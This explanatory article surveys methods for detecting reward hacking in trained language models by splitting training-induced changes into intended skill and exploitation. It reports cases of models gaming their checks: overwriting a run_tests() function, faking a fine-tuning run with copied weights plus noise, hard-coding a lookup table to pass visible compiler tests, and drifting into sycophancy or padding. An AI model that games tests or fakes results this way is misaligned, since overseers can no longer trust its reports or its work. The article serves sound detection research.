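# Detecting reward hacking by decomposing behavioural changes in trained models

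## Reward hacking and the change that training makes

Reward hacking happens when a machine-learning system scores well on its training reward without doing what its designers wanted. Designers can only partly measure their *intended objective*, such as working software or a helpful answer, so they train the system on a *proxy reward*, a score that a computer can calculate for every attempt. Training increases the proxy reward, which improves results on the intended objective only where the two agree.

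Reward hacking predates chatbots. *Specification gaming* (Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues, 2020) draws on a list of around 60 cases. In one, a robot arm was meant to stack a red Lego block on a blue one. Its reward was the height of the red block's bottom face, so it flipped the block over instead of stacking it.

Reward hacking is hard to isolate in a trained model because the training that teaches the model to cheat often also makes it better at the task, and both changes end up in the same weights. To separate them, one family of methods splits the whole change from training into components, in the hope that one component will contain most of the hack.

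### A coding example and a chat example

The coding case comes from *Steering RL Training* (2025), a post that compares ways of stopping reward hacking. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a small open model from Alibaba, on LeetCode programming problems. A function called run_tests() checked each solution, but the model's code could define its own run_tests(), which replaced the real one. The prompt gave the function's name but did not mention this loophole. *Steering RL Training* counts an answer as a hack if it passes the model's version of the tests but fails the real ones. Before training, the model hacked or tried to hack in 0.09% of answers. After training, it hacked in about 79%, and in another 14% it solved the problem correctly but still overwrote the test function. Some replacement functions returned without checking anything, and others only printed the test values. A second model,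 trained on the same problems with the loophole closed, hacked about 0% of the time.

In chat, no single line of code reveals reward hacking. In *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, Li, Lou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B against a reward model, a second network that has learned from human preferences to score answers. On Arena-Hard-Auto, a benchmark of chat prompts, the average answer grew from 1,171 to 2,343 tokens (word pieces) and the score rose from 77.2 to 90.6. The extra length did not help on this benchmark, because a version that scaled each reward down as the answer got longer relative to others for the same prompt reached 92.8 with an average of 1,178 tokens. With the smaller Qwen3-4B on another benchmark, AlpacaEval, ordinary training nearly tripled the length of answers while the score fell from 40.1 to 33.9.

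Length is the easiest of these surface features to count, but *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that reward models also favour jargon and vague statements far more than people do. Some state-of-the-art reward models overcorrect for length bias and penalise long answers, according to *One Bias After Another* (2026).

Human readers do not reliably notice when an answer is polished but lacks substance. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model to score well on a learned model of human approval. They gave people three minutes to judge answers to questions about a long passage. With a general-purpose reward model, training raised human approval by 9.4 percentage points but barely changed correctness. The share of wrong answers that people approved rose from 46.7%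 to 70.2%.

### Two meanings of the term

*Confusion around the term reward hacking*, an online essay, argues that the name covers two different phenomena. One is the exploitation of a misspecified reward, where training reinforces a strategy that the developers would have preferred not to reward. The other, which the essay calls "task gaming", is when a model cheats on a metric that it knows about from its task. For example, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked OpenAI's o1-preview to make a fine-tuning script run faster without changing its behaviour. After several failures, the model rewrote the script to copy the reference model and add random noise to the weights, so that it would look as though fine-tuning had taken place.

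The overwritten run_tests() is both, since the prompt named the test and training rewarded faking it. But either can occur alone. A chat model may become sycophantic because its reward model scores flattery highly, even though no prompt gave it a metric to game. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (2023) reports that some forms of sycophancy increased as an assistant was trained against the preference model for Claude 2. The essay also cites experiments in which models learned to cheat on tests without a faulty reward for cheating, either from reading documents about reward hacking or from training in which every outcome label was correct.

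The essay recommends keeping "reward hacking" for the exploitation of a training reward. That usage also suits methods that compare a model before and after training, because such exploitation depends on both the reward the model trained on and the reward its designers intended, and so can't be diagnosed from the model alone. However, if the base model already gamed tests, subtracting it from the trained model cancels out that behaviour, so the comparison misses cheating that the trained model still does.

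Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) gave the first formal definition of a hackable proxy in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*. A proxy is hackable if switching from one way of behaving to another can raise the proxy score while lowering the true reward, which captures the intended objective. Their example is a robot that cleans a house with an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to the owner. If the proxy counts only the attic, cleaning the attic scores 1 and cleaning the other two rooms scores 0, though the attic is worth 1 to the owner and the other two rooms together are worth 2. A proxy that counts the attic and the bedroom is not hackable, because no set of rooms can score higher on it than another set while being worth less to the owner.

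This is a very strict standard. Skalse and colleagues proved that if one allows every possible policy, including those that choose at random, two reward functions can be unhackable only when one of them is constant, and therefore useless for training. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) calls the definition too restrictive and proposes that hacking has occurred when the true reward falls below a set threshold. Neither definition is enough for an auditor. The 2022 definition describes a pair of reward functions, so it can't show whether a particular model has exploited the difference between them. A threshold on the total reward does apply to a particular model, but a model that improved a great deal and hacked a little could still score above it.

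### How training changes a language model

Reinforcement learning trains a language model in a loop. The model receives a prompt and writes several answers, drawing each token at random from its own predicted probabilities, and the reward function scores each one. Both examples above used a variant called GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which subtracts the group's average score from each answer's score and divides by the group's standard deviation. The algorithm then adjusts the weights, the billions of numbers that make up the model, so that answers above the average become more likely and answers below it less likely, usually with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. For example, if a model writes sixteen programs and four pass, three by solving the problem and one by overwriting the tests, and a pass earns 1 and a failure 0, then all four passing programs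 get +1.73, including the one that overwrote the tests, and the other twelve get −0.58. As *linear probes add little for verifiable reward hacking* explains, the method needs some variation in the rewards, because a group of answers that are all right or all wrong gives it nothing to learn from. The hack can be very rare at the start, since a rate of 0.09% is about one answer in 1,100, and the coding model found its loophole within 80 to 100 steps.

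Practitioners prefer a reward that a program can check wherever the task permits one. One reason, according to *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical book on this kind of training, is that a learned reward model is only an approximation, with flaws the trained model can exploit. The advice seems sound, but the coding example shows its limits, because the reward there was also a program.

### Activations, probes and sparse autoencoders

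Some decomposition methods use only a model's outputs, while others examine its internal computations. As a language model processes text, it computes a list of numbers for each token and updates that list at each layer. The list for one token at one layer is called an *activation*. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, writes it as a vector h with d entries. For example, the word "return" in a fake test function has one activation at the tenth layer and a different one at the twentieth.

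A *direction* in activation space is a fixed pattern across those d numbers, and each activation lies along it to some degree. Many researchers suppose that models represent concepts as directions. For example, *Neural Representations as New Modes of Interactivity* (2026) describes work that measures sycophancy by projecting activations onto a single direction. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) distinguishes the weak claim that concepts correspond to directions from the stronger claim that every activation is a sum of just a few of them. The evidence for the weak claim does not establish the stronger one.

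A *linear probe* is a simple classifier, typically a logistic regression, that learns such a direction from labelled activations. *Steering RL Training* built one from the base model's activations on hacking and non-hacking answers, then lowered the reward whenever the probe flagged an answer during training. The probe classified only 80% of answers correctly, yet the final models hacked 0% of the time. However, probes depend on their labels. Wen and colleagues found that a probing method that detects a deliberately planted coding flaw almost perfectly did no better than chance on the misleading answers that ordinary RLHF had produced.

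A *sparse autoencoder* needs no labels. Its encoder turns the activation into a much longer list of numbers, nearly all of them zero. Each number corresponds to a direction, called a feature, in a large learned dictionary, and the decoder rebuilds the activation by adding up the features whose numbers are not zero. In an invented example, the "return" in the fake test function might come out as a strong "Python function body" feature plus a weaker "unit test" feature. The features are hypothesised to match concepts a person would recognise, but someone still has to inspect each one to find out what it responds to. Crosscoders extend the same idea to two models with one shared dictionary.

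### The change and its parts

The thing to be split is a difference between two models on the same inputs. In weights it is an ordinary subtraction, trained minus base, one number at a time. In activations it is one vector minus another for the same token of the same text. In outputs it is usually a difference in rates or scores, such as 79% of answers against about 0%. Whatever the unit, the aim is to write

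*trained − base = intended part + hack + side effects and noise*

In the coding run, the intended change is better programming, the hack is overwriting the test function, and the side effects include whatever the model learned from a small extra reward for putting its code in the right format.

Writing the change as a sum is optimistic, because its parts can be hard to separate. In the 14% of answers that solved the problem and also overwrote the tests, the intended behaviour and the hack appear in the same text, so anyone who sorts whole answers has to put both in one category. The hack can also have several components. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, trained a small Llama model against a reward model and added a penalty for length. Answers got shorter, as intended, but the model also became overconfident and less accurate on open-ended factual questions,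 which had not happened in the runs without the penalty. When surface features are correlated in a reward model's scores, isolating one component and training it away may strengthen another.

Comparing the base model with the trained model is not enough to separate reward hacking from other changes, because the better programming, the fake tests and the formatting habit are all found only in the trained model. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) describes a method for finding features that one model has and another lacks. It notes that the method does not determine where such a feature came from, since developers may have trained it in deliberately or it may have emerged unintentionally from the data. Krakovna and colleagues made the same point about behaviour six years earlier. They placed the flipped Lego block at one end of a spectrum of unexpected solutions and, at the other, the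 37th move that the Go program AlphaGo played against Lee Sedol, and said that there was no objective way to tell the two kinds apart. Identifying the unwanted changes therefore also requires information about what someone wanted from the model, which the comparison does not provide.

A further comparison can help separate intended improvement from reward hacking. Li and colleagues' length-controlled run exposes the padding in the chat example, and a run with the loophole closed does the same for the coding model. Improvement that appears in both runs is probably intended, while anything that appears only in the run with the loophole is suspect. This assumes that the second run is free of hacking, which is hard to be sure of. *Steering RL Training* penalised every hack using perfect knowledge of which answers were hacks, and the resulting model wrote better code than the one from the loophole-free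 run. The paper raises the possibility that the loophole-free model may have been trying to define its own evaluation functions under names that nobody would think to search for. Even with a clean second run, the data may allow more than one way of splitting the change.

Decomposition is hardly worth the effort for finding overwritten tests, compared with reading what the model writes, because a short script that looks for a redefined run_tests() and reruns the real tests finds every case. But someone has to think of a hack before writing a script to detect it, and the main attraction of decomposition is that it could find hacks nobody thought to test for. Anthropic compares it to a diff tool, which shows programmers which lines of a file have changed so that they don't have to reread the whole program. It suggests that this sort of comparison might have caught, before release, the sycophancy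 that appeared in OpenAI's GPT-4o in April 2025. This is conjecture, since Anthropic had not yet applied the method to frontier models. The method also requires a lot of sifting, because one comparison can turn up thousands of features, of which only a small fraction may matter for safety.

An analyst first chooses what to compare, then splits the difference into components, decides which component is the hack, and finally tests that decision against evidence not used to make it.

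## Choosing the comparison and the assumption it needs

Each comparison splits the change from training into a shared part and a specific part. The meaning of "shared" depends on whether the comparison is between two models, two training runs or two prompts, so each comparison needs its own assumption for the result to be evidence of hacking.

### Four comparisons

The simplest option is to compare the trained model with its own base model. This cancels out any cheating that the base model already did. For example, *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) reports that OpenAI's small open model gpt-oss-20b already hacks often on School of Reward Hacks, a set of single-turn tasks. A before-and-after comparison on those tasks would show only the increase in hacking. Treating the whole difference between the models as hacking assumes that training taught the model nothing useful, which is rarely true.

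The result also depends on when in training the auditor makes the comparison. Beigi, Jin and Huang (2026), in *Proxy Reward Internalization and Mechanistic Exploitation*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen coding model on contest problems, using a test harness with three known loopholes. They also scored the model on complete tests not used in training. Its pass rate on the complete tests peaked at 0.49 near step 100 and then fell to 0.12, while its pass rate on the flawed tests rose to 0.86. A comparison with the base model would therefore have shown mostly better programming at step 100, but mostly exploitation of the loopholes by the end of training.

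A second option is to compare a hackable run with a clean run from the same base model. Changes that both rewards produced cancel out, including those caused by any flaw they share. What remains is evidence of hacking if the loophole was the only difference between the runs and both learned the real task equally well. Someone usually has to know about a loophole to close it, so this comparison suits the study of a known hack better than the search for an unknown one. An auditor can partly avoid this limitation by training the clean run on a slower and stricter evaluator, such as expert review, without knowing exactly which flaws it removes.

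Training several models on different proxies for the same intention, such as unit tests, a reward model and human ratings, removes the need to know the loophole in advance. The behavioural changes shared by all the models are then whatever every proxy rewarded, and the changes specific to one model are possible reward hacking. This works if the proxies have only the intended objective in common, so it fails when they have the same flaw. Eisenstein, Nagpal and Agarwal (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, found that combining several reward models reduced reward hacking but left some hacks untouched, because the models made similar errors. *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) reports a similar result with a panel of language models as evaluators. Late in training, the panel's reward kept rising while accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, fell. Both experiments combined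 the evaluators within one run rather than giving each proxy its own, but an exploit that works on every evaluator would also appear in every separate run, and so among the shared changes. Eisenstein and colleagues also found that reward models with different pretraining seeds made better ensembles than ones that differed only in their fine-tuning seeds, which suggests choosing proxies with as little common history as possible.

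The last option, which needs only one run, is to compare the changes that different prompts produce or reveal, and to treat what they share as suspect. Overwriting run_tests() works on every programming problem, whereas a correct solution depends on the problem, so a change that recurs across prompts may well be a hack (a later section describes a method that applies this idea to gradients). This assumes that hacks are more uniform than honest work, but some harmless changes are also uniform, such as putting code in the right format, and some hacks are not. Hard-coding the outputs that the tests expect, for example, takes different code for every problem.

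### Why the data do not settle the split

Suppose that K runs start from the same base model. The change in run k can be written as

*Δₖ = c + sₖ + eₖ, for k = 1, …, K*

Here Δₖ is a list of measured changes, c is the shared component, sₖ is the component specific to run k, and eₖ is noise, such as the luck of the random seed. Now take any list of numbers v of the same length, add it to the shared component and subtract it from every specific one:

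*(c + v) + (sₖ − v) = c + sₖ*

The prediction for every run is unchanged. If v is the hack, one of these decompositions puts it in the shared part and the other doesn't, and no measurement of the K runs can show which is correct. More runs don't help, because each adds its own unknown sₖ. Only the differences between runs are unaffected, since v cancels in Δ₁ − Δ₂. Even then, we can't distinguish a specific component from noise with a single run per reward, so each reward needs repeated runs with different seeds.

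The same algebra limits panels of judges. Afrin and Shihab (2026), in *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, write each judge's score as the true quality of an answer plus an offset for the prompt and an error that depends on the answer. Adding some quantity to the true quality and subtracting it from every judge's error leaves all the scores unchanged, so neither the scores nor the disagreements between judges can reveal an error that all the judges make. Adding judges reduces only the errors that differ between them. If the errors of five equally noisy judges have an average correlation of 0.5, averaging the scores still leaves 60% of a single judge's error variance, and adding more judges at that correlation cannot bring it below 50%.

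To detect an error that all the judges share, one needs an outside anchor, meaning a separate measure of quality. But the anchor has errors too, and Afrin and Shihab show that independent noise in a single anchor looks exactly like a shared error. Two anchors with independent errors solve this problem. Afrin and Shihab recommend anchors that work in different ways. A program that checks answers exactly could serve as one and a judge kept out of the panel as the other, whereas two language models from the same family would probably make similar errors.

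An invented example shows how different splits represent a hack. Two runs change a model's behaviour along three axes: task skill, test overwriting and verbosity. The change is (4, 3, 2) in run 1 and (4, 0, 2) in run 2. Only run 1's reward has the run_tests() loophole, but both rewards favour long answers. The three splits below all reproduce both runs exactly.

| Rule for the shared part | Shared | Specific to run 1 | Specific to run 2 |
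|---|---|---|---|
| Average of the runs | (4, 1.5, 2) | (0, 1.5, 0) | (0, −1.5, 0) |
| Smaller value on each axis | (4, 0, 2) | (0, 3, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Task skill only | (4, 0, 0) | (0, 3, 2) | (0, 0, 2) |

Using the average as the shared part assumes that the specific parts average zero. This leaves half of the overwriting in the shared part and gives run 2 a score of −1.5, which wrongly implies that training reduced a habit the run never had. The error shrinks with more runs. If one run in ten overwrites tests, only a tenth of its overwriting ends up in the shared part.

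The second rule, the coordinate-wise minimum, does better here because it isolates the overwriting completely. It relies on the assumption that a specific component can only add to a behaviour, never reduce it. However, it would treat extra skill the same way. If run 1 had learned more programming than run 2, the surplus would appear with the overwriting in run 1's specific part.

Only the third row matches what the designers wanted, and the person who wrote it had to know already that verbosity was a flaw. Verbosity increased equally in both runs, so the first two rules leave it in the "intended" part. A third run would help if its reward did not favour length, as with Li and colleagues' length-adjusted reward in the chat example. If the change in that run were (4, 0, 0), the coordinate-wise minimum of all three would also be (4, 0, 0).

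### Constraints and what they assume

To get a single answer, an analyst has to add a constraint, which brings an assumption about how training works. *Sparsity* is a common choice, and the crosscoders in a later section depend on a version of it. It favours the split whose specific parts have the fewest non-zero entries, which assumes that each reward adds only a few peculiar habits. On the overwriting axis of the example, two splits tie with one non-zero entry each. The shared value could be 0, with run 1 at +3, or 3, with run 2 at −3. Sparsity therefore doesn't determine whether run 1 picked up a habit or run 2 failed to. A third run without overwriting would break the tie in favour of 0. But this method picks the value most runs have, so if two of the three rewards had the loophole, overwriting would count as shared.

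*Orthogonality* requires the shared component to be at right angles to each specific component. This is not enough for the small example either, because the second and third rows of the table both satisfy it but differ on verbosity. Also requiring the shared component to be as large as possible selects the second row, which is wrong.

Statisticians have a more developed version of this idea for data that come in several large tables. Lock, Hoadley and colleagues (2011), in *Joint and individual variation explained (JIVE)*, start with matrices X₁ to Xₖ, each with its own variables in the rows but the same set of objects in the columns, and write each one as

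*Xᵢ = Jᵢ + Aᵢ + εᵢ*

where Jᵢ belongs to a joint structure that runs through all the matrices, Aᵢ is individual to one of them, and εᵢ is noise. The method limits the *rank* of J and of each Aᵢ, which is roughly the number of separate patterns each may contain. It also requires the joint patterns across the objects to be orthogonal to the individual ones. Lock and colleagues show that this orthogonality makes the joint and individual parts unique. To estimate them, the algorithm holds J fixed and finds the best individual parts, then holds those fixed and finds the best J, and repeats until the answer stops changing.

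They applied it to 234 brain tumour samples, with measurements of 23,293 genes and 534 microRNAs (small molecules that regulate genes). A permutation test suggested five joint patterns, which explained 14% of the variation in gene expression and 23% of the variation in microRNA. Another 58% of the variation in gene expression was structured but individual. The known subtypes of the tumour stood out in the small joint part and were not visible in plots of the individual parts. This suggests that shared structure can be meaningful, but the researchers could only see it because earlier work had already assigned subtypes to the tumours. They point out that individual structure might be a technical artefact or biologically interesting, and the decomposition doesn't show which.

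To use JIVE on training runs, an auditor would make one matrix per run, with prompts as the columns and measured changes in behaviour or activations as the rows. A joint pattern might be that every run improved on the same group of problems. Lock and colleagues advise first subtracting each row's mean to remove baseline differences. But if a model overwrote the tests on every prompt, this would set its whole overwriting row to zero, removing the hack from the data before the decomposition began.

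Researchers have used factorisations of this kind on fine-tuned models, although not to look for reward hacking. *JIVEAdapter* (Abdali and Cameron, 2026) builds the split into training. Its model learns several language tasks at once, and the change in its weights for task t is J + Iₜ, a joint part plus an individual part that the method keeps orthogonal to it. The results were competitive with those of other adapters, which are small trainable additions to a frozen model. When the training batches alternated between tasks, the joint part shifted towards the most recent task, so an auditor should expect that what counts as "shared" can depend on the order of the data. The method also removes from Iₜ any output direction that J uses, so if a hack used some of the same directions as real skill, that part of the hack would presumably end up in the joint component.

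In *Decomposing Task Vectors for Refined Model Editing* (2025), Damirchi, Abbasnejad and colleagues instead split models' weight changes after training into shared and unique parts. They project each model's change onto the directions that the other models' changes occupy. A direction counts as shared if it survives the projection nearly intact, with a cut-off of 0.85 where 1 is perfect overlap. The rest of the change is unique to that model. In tests on image classifiers, the shared parts carried over to datasets outside the pool better than the unique parts did, with average accuracies of 61.5% and 55.3%. This gives some support to the idea that shared changes hold general skill.

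Their experiment on toxic text comes closest to removing a hack. They fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on toxic text, then removed the part of the resulting change that was shared with seven other fine-tuned versions of the model, trained on subjects such as physics and Roman history. Subtracting the remaining, unique part from the original model lowered its toxicity score on the ToxiGen benchmark from 79.1 to 32.1, while its average on four tests of knowledge and reasoning fell from 35.9 to 34.2. Subtracting the whole change lowered the toxicity score only to 73.1, and the test average fell further, to 31.5.

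This is a good result, but the researchers had taught one model toxicity themselves and picked comparison models with unrelated training, so what was unique to that model was its toxicity. An auditor looking for an unknown hack can't be sure that what is unique to a model is the hack. JIVE and related methods are therefore a useful way to state the problem, but they are still untested as hack detectors.

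### When the axes are unknown too

The worked example was also easier than a real case because its axes were already named. Usually an analyst has to find the directions for skill and hacking in unlabelled numbers. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that this is impossible in general without further assumptions. In a *disentangled* representation, each underlying factor has its own coordinate, so changing one factor changes only that coordinate.

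Their theorem concerns two or more statistically independent factors, z. For infinitely many one-to-one functions f, f(z) has exactly the same distribution as z, even though nearly everywhere each coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z. For example, two independent standard normal factors form a round cloud on a scatter plot, and rotating the cloud by 45 degrees leaves it looking the same. If the factors were skill and hacking, the rotated axes would be proportional to their sum and their difference. Either pair could have generated the same data, so a method that uses only the data cannot determine which pair did.

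Locatello and colleagues then trained more than 12,000 models on seven image datasets to test how much this matters in practice. The random seed and the settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and the researchers could not identify the well-disentangled models without the true labels. The theorem covers arbitrary data, so a suitable method may still work on real data if it can exploit structure in that data. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) adds that some models may naturally converge on the right solution. However, a method's assumptions then have to match how the data arose.

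Goyal, Daumé and colleagues make such an assumption for language models in *Causal Differentiating Concepts*. They sort a model's responses into classes of behaviour and assume that, for each hidden concept, some pair of classes differs in that concept alone. Together with a simple model of how concepts produce behaviour, this lets them recover the concepts up to their order and scale. On synthetic data with two concepts and linear mixing, the recovered concepts had an average correlation of 0.99 with the true ones, compared with 0.76 for an ordinary autoencoder. In the coding example, the assumption would be that an honest correct answer differs in only one concept from an answer that solves the problem but also overwrites the tests. That seems plausible, but Goyal and colleagues acknowledge that they could not verify the assumption in their own case study of refusals in a real model.

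Comparing runs supplies some of the missing information with less effort. Knowing which run had the loophole is a kind of label, so comparing a clean run with a hackable one can do more than an unsupervised search through one model.

### Subtracting the clean run

The comparison between a clean and a hackable run resembles *difference-in-differences*, a method that economists use to estimate the effect of a policy. They measure how much a group changed after the policy and subtract the change in a group that the policy did not affect. Write B for the base model's measurements, C for those of the clean run and H for those of the hackable run. Then

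*(H − B) − (C − B) = H − C*

When both runs start from the same base model, comparing their changes from the base gives the same answer as comparing the two trained models directly, because the base cancels out. Measuring the base is still useful for seeing what each run learned, but it adds nothing to the estimate of how they differ.

We can treat H − C as the hack only if we assume that both runs learned the real task equally well. Suppose the clean run changes by (6, 0) on the axes of task skill and test overwriting, and the hackable run changes by (2, 5). The difference is (−4, 5), where the 5 is hacking and the −4 is programming skill that the hackable run didn't learn. The loophole may well have caused that shortfall, but an auditor who labelled the whole difference "the hack" would be counting missing skill as hacking behaviour.

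There is good reason to expect such a gap, because once a model can pass every test by overwriting the tests, all its answers to a prompt score the same, and GRPO, which needs rewards that vary, no longer improves its programming. The fall from 0.49 to 0.12 in Beigi and colleagues' experiment fits this explanation but goes beyond a halt in improvement, since the model did worse on the real task than it had earlier in the same run.

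But a model can score lower without having lost skill. At around step 180, Beigi and colleagues copied the hacking model and continued training one copy on the complete tests. Within 20 steps its hack rate fell from 0.40 to 0.06, and the share of solutions that passed both sets of tests recovered towards 0.49. This fast recovery suggests the model could still program but had stopped doing so. A deficit of −4 in outputs might therefore mean a skill the model never learned or one it no longer used, and the two could look quite different in its weights.

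After 80 steps on the complete tests, the copy hacked in only about 3% of answers. But when the researchers brought back the flawed tests, it was hacking in 25% of answers after 22 steps, whereas the original model had needed 164 steps to reach that rate. A clean run therefore has to start from a base model that never trained on the loophole, because a low hack rate is not enough to make it clean.

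An auditor can partly correct for unequal learning by matching the two runs on their real-task scores instead of their step counts. In the example, the auditor would go back to the point where the clean run had changed by (2, 0), and the difference from the hackable run would become (0, 5). But the clean model would then have had less training, so the side effects of training may no longer cancel.

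### Whether hacks stay specific

Comparisons across runs work best when a hack appears only in the run whose reward permitted it. A hack that spreads to new tasks within one model does not necessarily spoil the comparison, because a clean run would not have learned it. The comparison is less reliable when every run has some loophole and learning one hack makes others more likely.

In 2024, researchers trained GPT-3.5 Turbo on four datasets that rewarded behaviour such as sycophancy. The model then hacked 2.6 times as often on four other datasets, although the increase on individual datasets ranged from 1 to 19 percentage points.

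*Adversarial Reward Auditing for Active Detection and Mitigation of Reward Hacking* (2026) later reported transfer between quite different kinds of hack. Training on code gaming alone raised sycophancy from 36.2% to 58.7%, and training on sycophancy raised code gaming from 4.2% to 28.3%. An auditor who compared those two models would find some of each hack in both, and a coordinate-wise minimum would put the overlap in the "intended" part. The same experiments suggest that the hacks remain more distinct inside the model than in its behaviour. Detectors carried over fairly well between sycophancy and padding, with an AUC of 0.75 to 0.77, where 0.5 is chance. Between code gaming and the other two, the AUC was only 0.55 to 0.62.

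Skill at finding loopholes can transfer as well. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (2026) describes models that learned to exploit regulations. The best checkpoint trained only on historical regulations found over 15 percentage points more of the loopholes in synthetic and fictional rules than models trained directly on those rules. Transfer is often weaker. In *Countdown-Code* (2026), three models that had learned to cheat in a small testbed also cheated on LeetCode problems, but in only 10% to 14% of the answers that passed the visible tests. This rate was lower than on the easier HumanEval problems.

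In 2026, researchers trained two large open models, Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS 120b, on a varied set of hackable coding environments, using only reinforcement learning and without first teaching the models that the hacks existed. Both learned to hack, and they also hacked more than before in environments they had not trained on. But in a new environment they often tried one familiar exploit and then gave up, even where a little exploration would have revealed another, and they showed almost no misbehaviour on tests of character. The researchers' best guess was that the models had learned a set of tricks rather than a general disposition to cheat, though they allowed that longer or better-tuned training might have changed this. *It's Just a Small Weapon* used some of the same environments to train the smaller gpt-oss-20b, then tested it on programming tasks whose tests contradict the instructions,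 so that the model can pass only by cheating. Training the model beforehand to have a good character did not prevent the hacking.

A toolkit of tricks should help decomposition, since different rewards should then leave different tricks behind. But Beigi and colleagues' experiment suggests that a model's understanding of the hacks may persist when its reward changes. The researchers made three more copies of the model at step 180 and closed two of the three loopholes for each. Every copy moved to the remaining loophole, which accounted for 85% to 91% of its hacks, so each copy's behaviour was highly specific to its reward. They also asked the models about fixed examples of hacked code, and measured how often a model could tell that the code was wrong, predict that the flawed tests would accept it and explain why. The rate stayed at 0.73 in a copy with all three loopholes closed and at 0.71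 in the copy trained on the complete tests, compared with about 0.15 for honest models.

Comparing these copies would therefore show the tricks in the parts specific to each copy and this understanding of the tests in the shared part. It is debatable whether the understanding belongs with the hack, since a model could also use it to write code that passes the tests honestly. It does seem to contribute, because suppressing the corresponding directions in the model's activations cut the hack rate by 26 percentage points and barely affected coding accuracy in a setting with no tests to game. All these copies spent their first 180 steps learning from the same flawed tests, so to find the understanding by comparing runs, an auditor would need at least one run that was never trained on exploitable rewards.

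## Splitting a score gain into better work and exploitation of the evaluator

The simplest methods need only a model's outputs. An auditor scores the same answers twice, once with the evaluator from training and once with a stricter one. If P is the average score from the training evaluator and S the average from the stricter one, then P = S + (P − S), and so over a training run

*gain in P = gain in S + growth in the gap (P − S)*

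Suppose that training raises the pass rate from 40% to 85% on the training tests and from 30% to 45% on stricter tests. The 45-point gain on the training tests then splits into 15 points of better work and 30 points of growth in the gap between the two pass rates. The 15 points are the shared component, which appears under both evaluators, and the 30 points are the specific component, which appears only under the training evaluator.

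The sum works for any two scores on the same scale, but treating growth in the gap between them as reward hacking assumes that the two evaluators disagree only about hacks.

### Three pairs of evaluators

EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 kinds of exploit. Each exploit has its own flawed verifier (a program that checks answers), and a "secure" verifier checks the same answers without the flaw. Some exploits are trivial, such as adding a particular comment to the code. In a harder one, the verifier computes the expected outputs from the same inputs it passes to the submitted program, so the program can change those inputs to cases it can answer correctly. When EleutherAI trained Qwen 3 models on these problems, the gap between the two verifiers' rewards grew about a fifth as fast as the reward. The models rarely learned to hack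 unless the prompt told them to look for hacks.

*SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) applies the same subtraction to much larger programs. Its 30 tasks for coding agents range from a JSON parser to an operating system kernel. The agents could see a specification and a set of tests that each checked one feature. A held-out set of tests combined the same features without adding any requirements. On the task of writing a C compiler, the agent Codex ran the visible test programs through an existing compiler and stored the results in a 2,900-line lookup table. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and 0% of the held-out ones.

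An earlier attempt in the same run produced a genuine compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the held-out ones. The search program managing the agent chose the lookup table because it had the higher visible score. No weights changed, so the hack came from selecting among candidate programs rather than from training. The gap between visible and held-out scores still clearly separates the two programs, at 97 points for the lookup table and 10 for the genuine compiler.

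Chat answers have no held-out tests, so Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, planted a flaw of their own. In rubric-based training, a language model acts as judge and scores each answer against written criteria. Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on the reward

*proxy reward = clean reward + α × b*

where the clean reward is an ordinary judge's score, and b is 1 if a second judge finds a chosen feature in the answer and 0 if it doesn't. The features were particular words, a rigid format, phrases of blessing and self-praise. With α set to 0.5, the average gap between the proxy and clean rewards is half the share of answers that contain the feature. If 60% of answers praise themselves, for example, the gap is 0.3.

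Hacking appeared in six of the eight combinations of dataset and feature. Its onset ranged from step 68, for blessings in answers to health questions, to step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. Hacking began sooner for features that tended to occur in good answers early in training. The hacks that a model finds first may therefore be the hardest to separate from real improvements in quality.

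On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, the model scored 42.8 before training and 47.4 after training on the clean reward. It reached 44.4 when trained with the bonus for particular words, so it had improved and hacked in the same run. It fell to 36.1 when trained with the bonus for self-praise.

The split between proxy and clean reward is exact here because the researchers planted the bias themselves. But the clean judge is a language model with its own biases, and any gain from exploiting those biases counts as better work.

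Outside such an experiment, an auditor usually sees only the proxy score. Wang and colleagues therefore built an agent that read the prompts, answers and proxy scores from a training log, but not the clean reward. It compared early and late answers, guessed what the shortcut was, and searched for the step where it took off. The best version found the onset in all six hacking runs, within 16 steps of the reference in five of them and 82 steps away in the other. Monitors that judged each step in isolation missed three of the six, which suggests that much of the evidence lies in how the answers change over time.

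### What else widens the gap

An honest attempt with a bug can pass weak tests and fail strong ones. EleutherAI found that such bugs accounted for many of the apparent hacks in its published training run, because some of the flawed verifiers tested too few cases. A model that never looks for an exploit can therefore have a reward gap, and the gap can grow as the model learns to write nearly correct programs.

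*SpecBench* has the same problem on a larger scale. In one database task, an agent wrote separate code for each SQL command, with no shared record of columns and tables. The program passed 100% of the visible tests but only 35% of the held-out ones, because queries that combined the commands failed. This is reward hacking under Zhao and colleagues' definition, though they say the agent was not hacking deliberately. When they inspected the programs, they found few deliberate exploits and far more failures like this one.

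Other patterns in the *SpecBench* results also look more like limited ability than cheating. Weaker models had larger gaps than stronger ones, although nearly all the models passed almost every visible test. The gap at the 90th percentile grew by about 27 points for each tenfold increase in the size of the reference program, and larger programs are both easier to fake and harder to write correctly. A gap is therefore good evidence that the visible score overstates a program's quality, but weak evidence about whether cheating or limited ability caused it.

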